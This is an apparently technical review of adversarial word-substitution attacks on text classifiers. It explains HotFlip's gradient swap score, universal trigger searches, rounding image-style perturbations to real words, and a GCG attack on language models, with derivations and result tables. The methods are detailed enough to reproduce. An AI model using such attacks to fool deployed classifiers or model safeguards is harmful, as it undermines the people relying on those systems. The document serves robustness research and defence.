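These rules preserve grammar better than meaning. "Never" is an adverb, and deleting it reverses the meaning of a sentence. The genre keywords are even more likely to change the meaning, because the algorithm uses the same list for a genre whatever word it is replacing. Part of speech is the only filter, so any adjective on the list can replace any adjective in the review, and the algorithm picks the one that damages the prediction most. Word frequencies show which reviews a word tends to appear in, but not what it would mean in a particular sentence.

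### The results on film reviews and tweets

Samanta and Mehta tested the attack on IMDB reviews of action, comedy and drama films. Their network labelled 74.53% of the unaltered test reviews correctly. They compared the full attack with both a version that omits genre keywords and their own implementation of Liang and colleagues' method, which they call TextFool.

| Attack | Accuracy after attack | Reviews successfully perturbed | Attack success rate (calculated) |
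|---|---|---|---|
| With genre keywords | 32.55% | 90.64% | 89% |
| Without genre keywords | 57.31% | 42.76% | 40% |
| TextFool | 74.13% | 0.64% | 0.7% |

The last column is not in the paper but follows from its figures. The algorithm tries to flip every label the classifier gives, including wrong ones, which become right when flipped because the task has only two classes. The perturbed share is therefore the share of reviews flipped from right to wrong plus the share flipped from wrong to right, and the fall in accuracy is the first minus the second. With genre keywords the sum is 90.64 and the difference 41.98, so the attack turned 66.3% of all reviews from right to wrong and 24.3% from wrong to right. Since 74.53% were right to begin with, the success rate is 66.3 / 74.53, or 89%, much higher than the fall in accuracy suggests.

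The TextFool row is weak evidence about the original method. Samanta and Mehta warn that their implementation may not be exact, because the original paper did not fully explain its heuristics, and a program can't easily reproduce 15 minutes of human judgement per text. They also cite a public program called *textfool* as building on the ideas of Liang and colleagues, but its documentation says that it "has no relationship" to their paper. That program replaces words with synonyms and has a claimed success rate of about 17% on a classifier that predicts the gender of Twitter users.

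Samanta and Mehta's own attack on the same Twitter data perturbed 58.53% of the tweets and lowered accuracy from 63.43% to 50.10%. They list the share of tweets perturbed by TextFool as 0.03. This can't be a percentage, because 0.03% of the 2,004 test tweets is less than one tweet, while TextFool's reported 0.2-point drop in accuracy means a net four more tweets were misclassified. The figure may be a fraction, meaning 3%.

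It is unclear how many of the successes on film reviews were real errors by the classifier, because some edits changed what the review said. In one positive review, the attack changed "this one is a real winner" to "this one is a real whiner". The substitute is a typo that forms a valid word, but it turns the review's main compliment into an insult. The attack also deleted "interesting" from "an interesting 2 hours" in the same review, although the rules allow it to delete only adverbs. In a negative review, "plotless comedy" became "plotless funny", which is ungrammatical and adds a word of praise. Some edits are better, such as changing "vicious blood suckers" to "horrible blood suckers", which a vampire fan could still read as a recommendation. This is the effect the genre idea was meant to have.

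Genre keywords raised the success rate from 40% to 89%, but they are also the candidates with the weakest link to the original word's meaning. Many of the added successes are therefore probably reviews whose sentiment really did change. Samanta and Mehta report no human judgements that would show how many.

They do report an automatic similarity score from spaCy, a language-processing toolkit. The average similarity between original and altered reviews was 0.97 without genre keywords and, as expected, lower with them, at 0.92. But a high score is weak evidence that a review kept its meaning. SpaCy normally compares averages of word vectors, so a long review with a few changed words will score close to 1 almost regardless of what the new words mean.

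Retraining provides only weak evidence that the edits preserved the labels. When Samanta and Mehta retrained the network with altered training reviews, accuracy on the unaltered test set rose from 74.53% to 78.00%, whereas reviews with the wrong labels should have lowered it. But retraining with TextFool's reviews lowered accuracy to 68.14%, even though TextFool had altered hardly any of the test reviews and presumably altered few of the training reviews. Accuracy apparently changes by several points for reasons unrelated to the quality of the edits.

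The experiments also do not show how much the gradient contributed. Both versions of the attack use the same ranking, so comparing them measures the value of a larger candidate set. Samanta and Mehta did not try editing the words in random order with the same candidate sets, which might have flipped many of the same reviews with more edits.

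## HotFlip: scoring every possible word swap with one gradient

Samanta and Mehta ranked a review's words first and then looked for a replacement for each one in turn. HotFlip, which Ebrahimi and colleagues released in December 2017 and published at the ACL conference in July 2018, chooses the position and the replacement together. It uses a single gradient to estimate how much every possible replacement at every position would raise the loss, then makes the swap with the highest estimate. Ebrahimi and colleagues designed it for character-level classifiers and added only a short experiment on a word-level classifier. That experiment produced very few successful attacks, but other researchers later used the scoring rule.

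### The swap score

The derivation starts from one-hot vectors. Replacing word a with word b at position i changes two entries of the one-hot vector x_i: the entry for a falls from 1 to 0, and the entry for b rises from 0 to 1. The change is therefore a vector with −1 in one place, +1 in another and zeros everywhere else. Its dot product with the gradient leaves only two terms:

J(new) − J(old) ≈ ∂J/∂x_i(b) − ∂J/∂x_i(a)

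It may seem odd to differentiate with respect to the entry of a word that isn't in the text, since no text can contain a hundredth of a word. But the network multiplies the one-hot vector by its embedding table, and this multiplication works just as well with fractions. Raising b's entry by a small amount δ adds δ · e_b to the word vector at position i, where e_b is b's own vector. If g_i is the loss gradient at that word vector, the loss changes by about δ(g_i · e_b). The derivative is therefore g_i · e_b, and the swap score becomes

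g_i · e_b − g_i · e_a = g_i · (e_b − e_a)

For a word-level classifier, HotFlip's score is exactly the first-order estimate, with e_b as the new vector and e_a as the old one. In the one-hot form, multiplying the embedding table by g_i gives one number for each word in the vocabulary. Subtracting the current word's number from each gives the scores for position i. The backward pass computes g_i for all positions at once, so one forward and one backward pass are enough to get all 200,000 scores for a 20-word text and a 10,000-word vocabulary.

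In the toy example, "good" has the vector (1, 1) and the gradient is (−1, −0.2). The last column gives each word's cosine similarity to "good", which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles.

| Word | g · e | Swap score | Cosine with "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | −1.20 | 0 | 1 |
| fine | −0.98 | 0.22 | 0.998 |
| decent | −1.16 | 0.04 | 0.984 |
| poor | 0.78 | 1.98 | 0.048 |
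| awful | 1.38 | 2.58 | −0.394 |
| table | 0.10 | 1.30 | −0.581 |

Without restrictions, HotFlip picks "awful", followed by "poor", which the sign-matching rule had ranked below "fine". Both words reverse the review's meaning.

Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore restrict word swaps to candidates whose cosine similarity to the original is above 0.8. *OutFlip* includes this restriction in the formula, maximising the score only over words that meet the similarity threshold and have the same part of speech. In the example, the threshold leaves "fine" and "decent", and HotFlip picks "fine" for an estimated gain of 0.22, less than a tenth of the estimate for "awful". With the logistic regression used earlier, this swap only just brings the review to the decision boundary, so it would fail on a slightly more confident classifier.

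### Beam search and its cost

One swap is often not enough. A greedy attacker would make the best-scoring swap, compute a new gradient and repeat. HotFlip can also use a beam search, which keeps several partly edited texts in play. With a beam width of b and a budget of r swaps, it works like this:

1. Compute the gradient for the original text and keep the b swaps with the highest scores.
2. Make each of these swaps in its own copy of the text, and compute a new gradient for each copy.
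3. Score all further swaps in all the copies, add each score to the total of the swaps already made in that copy, and keep the b highest totals.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a text has the wrong label or contains r swaps.

The total for three swaps is the sum of their scores, each computed on the text with the earlier swaps already made. Papernot and colleagues, by contrast, never updated their derivatives.

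An attacker could measure the loss exactly by running the classifier on every possible swap. In a 20-word text with a vocabulary of 10,000, each position has 9,999 alternatives, so one exact step takes 199,980 forward passes. Ebrahimi and colleagues put an exact beam search at O(brL|V|) forward passes, where b is the beam width, r the number of swaps, L the length of the text and |V| the size of the vocabulary. HotFlip needs O(br) forward passes and as many backward passes. For the same text and vocabulary, with a beam width of 10 and three swaps, HotFlip needs at most 30 of each, while the exact search needs up to six million forward passes.

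These counts leave out the dot products. With 300-number word vectors, filling the grid takes about 60 million multiplications. Kim's convolutional network needs about 6 million to process a 20-word text, so scoring all the swaps takes about as much computation as ten forward passes, which is still far less than 200,000 passes.

HotFlip's running total is a sum of estimates and doesn't use the true loss of the edited text, which every forward pass in step 2 also gives. An attacker who used the true loss could discard a failed swap immediately, without extra computation.

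### Why the estimate fails over long jumps

The swap score is the first term of a series. Writing d for the difference between the new and old word vectors,

J(new) − J(old) = g · d + ½ dᵀHd + …

where H is the table of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient itself changes as the word vector moves. Doubling the length of the jump doubles the first term but quadruples the second. For the toy logistic regression, the terms can be worked out exactly:

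| Swap | First term only | First two terms | True rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| good → fine | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| good → awful | 2.58 | 32.5 | 23.5 |

The second term makes the estimate more accurate for the short jump to "fine", but it overshoots by nine for the long jump to "awful", and correcting this would take further terms. Adding terms is therefore not a reliable fix for long jumps, and second derivatives take more computation than gradients.

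In Kim's network, second derivatives would not capture another source of error. Its class scores, like those of other ReLU networks, follow straight lines with occasional kinks. They have no curvature except at the kinks, so the estimate of a class score is exact until a swap crosses one. Suppose a filter's highest window score is 0.5 and a swap lowers that score by 2. If no other window has a positive score, the filter's output falls by only 0.5, a quarter of the estimated fall, because the ReLU stops it at zero. If the highest score is instead −0.5 and a swap raises it by 2, the output rises from 0 to 1.5, but the estimated rise is zero because the ReLU was blocking the gradient. Max-pooling causes the same kind of error whenever a swap changes which window scores highest.

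A longer jump in embedding space usually crosses more kinks, but the one-hot form doesn't show how long the jump is. "Fine" is 0.22 units from "good" and "table" is 4.03 units away, but both swaps count as a step of length √2 in one-hot space. HotFlip treats inserting or deleting a character as a series of swaps, since all the later characters in the word shift. It divides the score by √(2N), where N is the number of swaps, so that a long series doesn't win merely because it changes more entries. For single word swaps, N is always 1, so the division doesn't account for differences in embedding distance.

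The cosine threshold limits the jumps indirectly, and not by much. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.8 are still 0.63 times that length apart. Cosine also ignores length, so a word at (3, 3) would count as identical to "good" at (1, 1).

Swaps can also change each other's effect on the loss. Suppose the review contains "good" twice and the logistic regression gives it the same 0.9 probability of being positive. Replacing one "good" with "fine" raises the loss by 0.59, but replacing both raises it by 2.20, nearly four times as much, because the first swap moves the review to a steeper part of the loss curve. With the original gradient, each swap scores 0.22, for a total of 0.44. HotFlip computes a new gradient after the first swap, which raises the second swap's score to 1.10 and the total to 1.32. This is still too low, but it is three times the total from the original gradient.

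With max-pooling, two swaps that do almost nothing separately can have a large effect together. Suppose a filter contributes to the positive class and its two best windows, in different parts of the review, score 3.0 and 2.9. Lowering the first window's score by 2 reduces the filter's output by only 0.1, because the second window takes over. Lowering only the second window's score does nothing. Lowering both scores by 2 reduces the output by 2.0. HotFlip scores the first swap highly because its estimate doesn't account for the second window, and after that swap, the new gradient gives the second swap a high score. An attacker who tested each swap by its true loss might have discarded the first one. The estimate's error helps here, but in other texts it will cause HotFlip to waste swaps on lowering one window's score when another window scores nearly as high.

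### Character swaps

Readers can usually work out a misspelt word, so a character-level attack needs few restrictions. Ebrahimi and colleagues required only that an edited word not be in the vocabulary, which stops the attack from turning one real word into another. They attacked a CharCNN-LSTM, in which convolutional filters read the characters and pass their output to an LSTM. The model sorted news items from the AG's News dataset into four topics. In one item, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the prediction from World, with 57% confidence, to Sci/Tech, with 95% confidence. With a beam width of 10 and up to 10% of the characters changed, the attack succeeded on more than 90% of the items, even when success required 0.9 confidence in the wrong topic.

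Ebrahimi and colleagues then trained the classifier on HotFlip's examples alongside ordinary text, a defence called adversarial training. The attack's success rate fell from 98.16% to 69.32%, and the error rate on unaltered text fell slightly, from 8.27% to 7.65%. To save time, they generated the training examples by making all the top-scoring swaps at once from a single gradient. They tested the classifier against a beam search, which is a stronger attack, and they give this as the main reason so many attacks still worked.

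### The word-level test

For the word-level experiment, Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked Kim's network, trained to label sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of film-review sentences, as positive or negative. They allowed a swap only under three conditions:

- The cosine similarity between the two word vectors is above 0.8.
- Both words have the same part of speech.
- The original is not a stop word (a very common word such as "the" or "of"), and the replacement is not another form of the same word, such as "films" for "film".

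With these rules, HotFlip found only 41 successful examples, each with one or two swaps. This is 2% of the test sentences that the network had labelled correctly.

Some of the 41 are good attacks. In one negative sentence, the reviewer calls *Enigma* "a good name for a movie" but describes the film as "deliberately obtuse and unapproachable". Changing "good" to "terrific" switched the network's prediction to positive, though a reader would still take the sentence as a complaint, since the praise is only for the title. In another, "nice" becomes "wonderful" in a sarcastic remark about a "vomit bath". Both swaps replace mild praise with strong praise in an otherwise negative sentence, and the network apparently gives the stronger word too much weight. Ebrahimi and colleagues call such examples interesting and intuitive but "not abundant", and conclude that they pose less of a threat to word-level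 models.

Other swaps are less convincing. One changes "culkin exudes none of the charm or charisma" to "culkin infuses none of the charm or charisma", which is not quite idiomatic English. The paper's human evaluation covers only character-level examples, so it is unclear how many of the 41 word-level examples readers would accept.

The 2% has at least three possible explanations. The network may be robust, the constraints may allow almost no word swaps, or the search may miss attacks that exist. The experiment can't distinguish between them because it used only one network, one set of constraints and one search method.

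Later work gives the most support to the constraints. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) tested stricter constraints on TextFooler, a black-box attack that replaces words with synonyms. They kept its search method but required greater similarity between words and between sentences, and added a grammar checker. The success rate dropped from over 80% to under 20%. They chose the stricter thresholds by asking people whether the edited texts kept their meaning. TextFooler's original outputs had averaged 3.28 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 meant readers agreed that the meaning was preserved. Many of the lost successes were therefore probably texts whose meaning had changed.

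TextFooler usually sets its word similarity threshold at 0.5 and HotFlip sets its own at 0.8, but the numbers are not directly comparable. TextFooler measures similarity with word vectors adjusted to push antonyms apart, and Ebrahimi and colleagues don't mention any such adjustment for HotFlip. HotFlip's rules could therefore allow few words and still let some antonyms through.

*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) found a similar gap between raw and valid success when it tested language models with GCG, a gradient-guided search that swaps tokens in a prompt. All of the attacks succeeded under a loose similarity threshold of 0.75, but only 6.7% passed a stricter check that the query still meant the same. Language models differ a lot from Kim's network, but here too the requirement to preserve meaning accounts for nearly all of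 the difference between a very high and a very low success rate.

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) compared HotFlip with an exhaustive search in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, using shallow convolutional networks and a fixed set of permitted changes. The exhaustive search tries every combination of these changes, so it finds an attack if one exists. They list SST sentences for which the exhaustive search found a label-flipping change and HotFlip did not. HotFlip therefore misses some attacks, as its estimation errors would suggest, but these examples don't show how often this happens.

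Ebrahimi and colleagues could have tried every permitted one- and two-word swap in their own test with little computation. Suppose a sentence has ten replaceable words with five permitted replacements each. There are 50 possible single swaps and 1,125 possible pairs, so trying them all would take 1,175 forward passes through a small network. The gradient saves much more work when any of 10,000 words can go anywhere than when the rules permit only a handful. An exact search would have shown how many of the remaining 98% of sentences had no successful attack of one or two swaps.

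The result supports only the narrow claim that replacing one or two words with close neighbours rarely flips this network's label. The *OpenAttack* version of HotFlip had a 47% success rate against BERT, which is presumably no easier to fool than Kim's network. Its looser rules for candidate words are the most likely reason for the difference. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) reports that TextFooler's success rate fell from 84.99% to 16.11% in one test and from 90.47% to 13.74% in another, after its researchers closed a loophole in the attack's similarity check and added augmented training data. Because they changed both the attack's rules and the classifier, the figures don't show how much each change contributed.

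Strict constraints probably explain most of the 2%, though missed attacks account for an unknown share. The figure is a poor guide to how a sentiment classifier would cope with an attacker under fewer constraints, as researchers showed in 2019 by dropping the requirement to replace words with similar ones.

### One trigger phrase for many inputs

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, used HotFlip's score to search for a "universal trigger", a short phrase that causes errors when placed in front of any text. This is an insertion attack, since the original words stay in place. The attacker substitutes words only during the search, repeatedly swapping the trigger's words for better ones. Once the trigger is found, anyone can use it without access to the classifier's gradients.

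The search starts with a placeholder such as "the the the" in front of a batch of texts. For a trigger meant to make positive reviews look negative, the attacker computes the loss for the label "negative" and tries to lower it. At each trigger position, the new word is the one that minimises

(e_new − e_old) · ḡ

where ḡ is the gradient at that position, averaged over the batch. Averaging works because every text in the batch has the same word at that position. The difference between the vectors is therefore the same for all of them, and the average of the separate estimates equals one estimate with the average gradient. Scoring the vocabulary for a thousand reviews takes no more dot products than scoring it for one.

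The vocabulary is nearly unrestricted, so the jumps between word vectors can be long and the estimates poor. Wallace and colleagues therefore take the 20 best-scoring words for a position and measure the true loss of each on the batch. They found that testing several candidates "greatly improves results", which is direct evidence that the word with the best estimate is often not the best word. A wider beam, however, brought little or no improvement in text classification.

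"Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP" tested the method on a BiLSTM trained on SST. The search excluded a list of sentiment words to rule out trivial triggers such as "amazing". It found "zoning tapping fiennes", which lowered the BiLSTM's accuracy on positive sentences from 86.2% to 29.1%, and "comedy comedy blutarsky", which lowered accuracy on negative sentences from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer triggers reduced accuracy further. On positive sentences, accuracy was 46% with a one-word trigger and 13% with a ten-word trigger.

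These effects are much larger than HotFlip's 2% on the same kind of sentence, even though a single phrase had to work for every sentence. The comparison is loose because the classifiers differ, but the bigger difference is that a trigger doesn't have to resemble any word in the review, which gives the attacker far more freedom. It also means that readers will notice the trigger. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) later produced triggers that look more natural to people.

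Some triggers work because of patterns in the training data. Wallace and colleagues also attacked classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Adding "nobody" to the front of the second sentence cut one recurrent model's accuracy on true inferences from 89.49% to 0.03%. Of all the words in the training data, "nobody" is the most strongly associated with contradictions. Words chosen only by this association worked nearly as well, with "no" reducing another model's accuracy to 2.26%. An attacker with the training data would hardly need the gradient for this task. Some of the changed predictions are arguably not errors, since "nobody" or "no" in front of a sentence can look like a negation.

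In 2019, Behjati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used a different update to find universal phrases in *Universal Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*. They moved each inserted word's vector along the gradient, then projected the result onto a real word by choosing the one whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to it. On an LSTM trained on AG's News, inserting the word "abandonware" at the start of every item lowered accuracy from 93.42% to 49.72%. Five words chosen this way lowered it to about 25%, chance level for four topics, while five random words lowered it by only about 5%.

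The effect also depended on the architecture. Inserting one word left accuracy at 89.07% for a bidirectional LSTM and 87.92% for a mean-pooled LSTM, though inserting three brought both below 30%. For the plain LSTM, a word at the start did far more harm than one at the end, which left accuracy at 88.72%. This is surprising because the network classifies from its last state, which is furthest from the start of the text. Gradients shrink over long distances, but a distinctive first word might push the LSTM into a state that affects how it processes everything afterwards.

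Wallace and colleagues found that the swap score converged faster than gradient steps followed by projection. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, compared the two again on SST without banning sentiment words. They also added a baseline that samples words at random and keeps those that worsen the true loss most.

| How the trigger was chosen | Accuracy on positive sentences | Accuracy on negative sentences |
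|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 91.0% | 89.3% |
| By hand ("bad bad bad", "positive positive") | 37.8% | 47.2% |
| Gradient step, then nearest word | 68.0% | 39.0% |
| Random words, selected by true loss | 11.3% | 20.3% |
| Swap score | 8.6% | 9.3% |

The swap score beats projection by a wide margin in both columns, but it beats random sampling by only 3 points in one and 11 in the other. Arockiaraj and colleagues don't say how many random words they sampled, so it is hard to compare how much computation the two methods need. The task also favours random sampling, because a film-review vocabulary contains many words like "pointless" and "lifeless", and almost any of them can work as a trigger. Readers might agree that a review beginning "sucks lifeless lifeless" has become partly negative. With sentiment words banned, effective triggers are probably much rarer and the gradient more useful, but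 Arockiaraj and colleagues did not run the random baseline under that rule.

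## 2018: turning a changed word vector back into a real word

HotFlip scores only the vectors of real words, so its substitutions are always in the vocabulary. An attacker who uses FGSM or another image attack on text gets vectors that match no word, and must project each one onto a real word. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour rounding, picks the word whose vector is closest. Papernot and colleagues had avoided projection in 2016 with their sign-matching search.

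### Perturbing vectors without producing a text

Projection is necessary only if somebody has to read the result. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, perturbed word vectors to train better LSTM classifiers and never turned them back into words. They joined all the word vectors of a text into one long vector s and moved it by

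r = −ε · g / ‖g‖, where g = ∇ₛ log p(y | s)

Here p(y | s) is the probability of the correct label, so −g is the loss gradient. Dividing by the gradient's length makes the total movement exactly ε, and the vectors of words with larger gradients move farther. At each training step, Miyato and colleagues computed r for the current network and trained the network to label both the original and the perturbed text correctly.

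A network could make a perturbation of fixed size ε harmless by learning very long word vectors, so Miyato and colleagues rescaled the vectors to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the training text. The 256-number vectors they used on IMDB film reviews then have a typical length of about 16. An ε of 5 worked well. If that perturbation were spread equally over the 239 words of an average review, each word's vector would move by 5/√239, or about 0.32, which is 2% of the typical length, so rounding each vector to the nearest word would almost certainly return the original review.

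These small movements still cut the classifier's error rate on IMDB from 7.39% to 6.21%, while random perturbations of the labelled reviews only cut it to 7.20%. Miyato and colleagues explain that in a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to the gradient and so hardly affects the loss. The same geometry is a problem for an attacker who rounds a changed vector to a real word, because the directions from one word to most others are probably also nearly at right angles to the gradient.

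Miyato and colleagues propose the method only as a regulariser, to make the classifier's output more stable so that it does better on new texts. They do not present it as a defence, since a perturbed vector matches no word and a real adversary presumably can't reach the embedding layer.

Their lists of neighbouring words mix opposites, as Kim's do. In the network trained without perturbations, "bad" was the third-closest word to "good", ahead of "excellent", "fine" and "nice". Adversarial training moved "bad" down to 19th place, but most classifiers are not trained this way.

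### Three ways to move the vectors

In *Adversarial Texts with Gradient Methods*, Gong and colleagues (2018) perturbed all the word vectors of a text with methods designed for images, then rounded each one to the nearest vector in GloVe, a widely used set of pretrained word vectors. Miyato and colleagues had left out this rounding step. Gong and colleagues withdrew the paper two days after posting it, saying that it "lacks some crucial details" and that they would submit a full version later. The withdrawal notice contains no corrected numbers, so the results below come from the original version and deserve some caution.

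One of the three methods is FGSM. Another is its unsigned variant, FGVM, which moves each coordinate in proportion to its gradient instead of by a fixed amount:

x′ = x + ε · ∇ₓ J

FGVM therefore changes the sensitive coordinates a lot and the others very little. It moves the word vector in the same direction as Miyato and colleagues' perturbation.

DeepFool looks for the smallest change that flips the label. For two classes, let f(x) be a score that is positive for one class and negative for the other. DeepFool then works like this:

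1. Treat f as linear around the current point, and compute the shortest step to where it would reach zero, r = −f(x) · ∇f / ‖∇f‖².
2. Take the step and recompute f and its gradient. Repeat until the label changes.
3. Multiply the total movement by an overshoot factor, so that the result lies clearly on the other side of the boundary.

With more than two classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to the boundary with each of the other classes and moves toward the nearest boundary. The three methods differ in direction and step length, but all of them produce vectors that the attacker must round to those of real words.

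### What rounding does to a step

A word's region of the embedding space consists of the points closer to its vector than to any other word's, and rounding turns every point in that region into that word. In the toy example, "good" is at (1, 1) and the loss gradient is (−1, −0.2), so FGSM moves the vector to (1 − ε, 1 − ε). The table uses the example's logistic regression, which has weights (10, 2) and gives the review a 0.9 probability of being positive. The review's weighted sum has to fall by 2.2 for the label to flip.

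| ε | Perturbed vector | Fall in sum before rounding | Nearest word | Fall in sum after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | (0.95, 0.95) | 0.6 | good | 0 |
| 0.2 | (0.8, 0.8) | 2.4 | fine | 2.2 |
| 1 | (0, 0) | 12 | fine | 2.2 |
| 1.5 | (−0.5, −0.5) | 18 | awful | 25.8 |
| 3.5 | (−2.5, −2.5) | 42 | table | 13 |

For any ε below about 0.083, the vector rounds back to "good" and the perturbation disappears. Above that, the nearest word is "fine", then "awful" once ε passes about 1.22, and "table" once it passes about 3.08. The damage grows steadily with ε before rounding, but after rounding it changes only when the nearest word changes, so raising ε from 0.2 to 1 has no effect. A larger ε can even do less damage, since "table" does less than "awful".

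The review keeps its meaning only at step lengths that lead to "fine", which barely reaches the decision boundary. "Decent" would also preserve the meaning, but the path never enters its region.

FGVM instead moves the vector five times as far along the first coordinate as along the second. As the step grows, the nearest word changes from "good" to "fine", then "poor", then "awful". It never becomes "table", which lies far away along the second coordinate. Keeping the magnitudes therefore avoids the nonsensical word here, but not words with the opposite meaning.

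DeepFool looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, so rounding to a real word can undo its effect. Suppose the same classifier gave the review a 99% probability of being positive. DeepFool would stop at the boundary, at about (0.56, 0.91), which rounds to "fine". But "fine" lowers the sum by only 2.2 when 4.6 is needed, so the classifier still gives the review a 92% probability of being positive. The step would have to be more than two and a half times as long to reach the next word, "poor". Without rounding, a tiny overshoot is enough to cross the boundary. Gong and colleagues had to use large overshoot values, so the change was no longer minimal, as DeepFool intends.

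Rounding is even harder with real word vectors. The boundary between two words' regions lies halfway between their vectors. A step crosses the boundary with another word only if it is longer than D/(2c), where D is the distance to that word and c is the cosine of the angle between the step and the direction to that word. In the toy example, the cosine for "fine" is 0.95, so a step slightly longer than half the distance is enough. In 300 dimensions, directions rarely align this closely. If the directions to 10,000 other words were random, the best of them would have a cosine of only about 0.22 with the gradient, so the step would have to be more than twice as long as the distance to that word.

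By that point, the perturbed vector is also more than twice that distance from both words, so even the nearest word is not close to it. Trained word vectors aren't random, and the real figures may be better for the attacker. But this plausibly explains why rounding in a large embedding space would produce either the original text or strange replacements.

### Accuracy before and after rounding

Gong and colleagues measured how often a convolutional network was right when it read the perturbed vectors directly and when it read the rounded text. They used IMDB reviews and Reuters news items, with Reuters-2 being a version of the news data with two classes. These are some of the results for FGSM:

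| Data | ε | Accuracy before rounding | Accuracy after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.25 | 12.13% | 67.70% |
| IMDB | 0.40 | 12.13% | 13.34% |
| Reuters-2 | 0.40 | 1.46% | 64.95% |

On IMDB, rounding undoes most of the attack at ε = 0.25 but almost none of it at ε = 0.40, even though the step is only 60% longer. As the toy example suggests, this is probably because many vectors are still inside their original regions at 0.25 but outside them at 0.40.

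With two balanced classes, unreadable text should leave accuracy near 50%. The rounded text lowered it to 13.34%, so the replacements pushed the network towards the wrong label. They may have done so by changing what the reviews said, in which case the network's new labels would be correct.

On Reuters-2, the network made almost no correct predictions before rounding but got nearly two thirds right afterwards, at the same ε that worked well on IMDB. This may be because words with similar vectors usually share a topic but not a sentiment. Replacing "wheat" with a neighbour such as "corn" leaves a farming story about farming, whereas replacing "good" with "bad" reverses a review. If so, the attack with rounding works better on IMDB, where the substitutions are also more likely to change the true label.

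### Close neighbours that are not synonyms

In one IMDB example that illustrates the problem, Gong and colleagues' attack changed a reviewer's rating from "4/10" to "7/10". The two ratings appear in the same places in reviews, so their vectors are probably close together, but one is negative and the other is positive. A classifier that changes its label from negative to positive after this edit has classified the edited review correctly.

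Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) warn of the same problem with word2vec vectors in *TextBugger*, where "better" can be the nearest neighbour of "worst". Other replacements by Gong and colleagues make no sense. One changed "cliché" to "TahitiNut", which looks like a user name. The vocabulary of vectors trained on web text can include many such strings, and rounding treats them like any other word.

To measure the quality of their texts, Gong and colleagues used Word Mover's Distance (WMD). This is the least total movement needed to turn the words of one text into the words of another, with distances measured between word vectors:

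WMD = min over T of Σ T_ij · ‖e_i − e_j‖

T_ij is the share of the text's words that moves from word i to word j, and the shares must add up to each text's word frequencies. When one word in a text of n words is replaced, the distance between the original and changed texts is the distance between the two word vectors divided by n. In a ten-word version of the toy review, this distance is 0.022 for changing "good" to "fine" and 0.253 for changing it to "awful".

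Gong and colleagues say that WMD is closely related to the quality of the altered texts. It does penalise replacements like "table", and it gives a better score to texts with fewer changes. But it measures meaning with the same kind of distance that the attack uses to pick replacements. Rounding chooses the closest word, and WMD gives close words a better score even if they mean the opposite. In the untreated embedding space of Miyato and colleagues, "bad" was closer to "good" than "fine" was. If those vectors had similar lengths, WMD would rate changing "good" to "bad" as a smaller edit than changing it to "fine". Because WMD is divided by n, reversing one judgement in a 200-word review also barely affects the score.

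Gong and colleagues also claim that their attacks produce very high-quality texts that differ from the originals by only a few words, and that changing one word is often enough. Their own figures make it doubtful that this is generally true. A one-word change that flips the label may well be a case like "4/10", and the large values of ε and overshoot suggest that many texts needed much more than a one-word change.

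### Independent tests of rounding

Li and colleagues reran the FGSM and DeepFool versions as baselines for their own attack. They used Kim's convolutional network and an LSTM, with short Rotten Tomatoes film reviews and longer IMDB reviews.

| Classifier | Data | FGSM: success rate | FGSM: words changed | DeepFool: success rate | DeepFool: words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | Rotten Tomatoes | 25.7% | 7.5% | 28.5% | 5.4% |
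| CNN | IMDB | 36.2% | 10.6% | 23.9% | 2.7% |
| LSTM | Rotten Tomatoes | 25.0% | 6.6% | 24.4% | 11.3% |
| LSTM | IMDB | 31.5% | 9.0% | 26.3% | 3.6% |

Changing a random 10% of the words fooled these networks less than 2% of the time, so some of the gradient's information survives rounding. FGSM moves every word whose gradient isn't exactly zero, but only 7% to 11% of the words ended up different, so rounding evidently undid most of the moves.

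These success rates are compatible with Gong and colleagues' results on IMDB. Li and colleagues' convolutional network labelled 89.4% of unaltered IMDB reviews correctly. If Gong and colleagues' network started from about the same level, its accuracy of 67.70% under the attack at ε = 0.25 means that the attack fooled it on roughly a quarter of the reviews it had got right, rising to about 85% at ε = 0.40. Li and colleagues' 36.2% success rate lies between the two, though they don't give the ε they used.

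Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Elephant in the Room*, compared the quality of the texts that different attacks produced. Any attack can produce cleaner text if it fools the classifier less often, so they tuned each attack to reduce the classifier's accuracy to a similar level and compared the texts that had fooled it. One of their measures was BLEU, which scores the overlap in words and short phrases with the original text from 0 to 100, where 100 means the texts are identical. The table shows results for short Yelp reviews and a BiLSTM with attention, a layer that gives more weight to some words than to others. The classifier's accuracy on the unaltered reviews was 96.8%.

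| Attack | Milder setting: accuracy | Milder setting: BLEU | Stronger setting: accuracy | Stronger setting: BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, rounded | 88.7% | 15.4 | 72.7% | 2.7 |
| FGVM, rounded | 83.9% | 7.6 | 77.8% | 4.6 |
| DeepFool, rounded | 86.8% | 13.4 | 72.1% | 3.1 |
| HotFlip | 80.3% | 85.6 | 75.3% | 80.0 |

HotFlip did more damage than any of the rounding attacks in the milder setting and still left most of the text intact. BLEU normally averages the overlap in sequences of one to four words. As a rough estimate, if an attack replaced words at random positions, a BLEU score of 15.4 would mean it had replaced about half of them, and 2.7 about three quarters. HotFlip's score of 85.6 would mean about 6%, or two words in an average Yelp review of 34 words.

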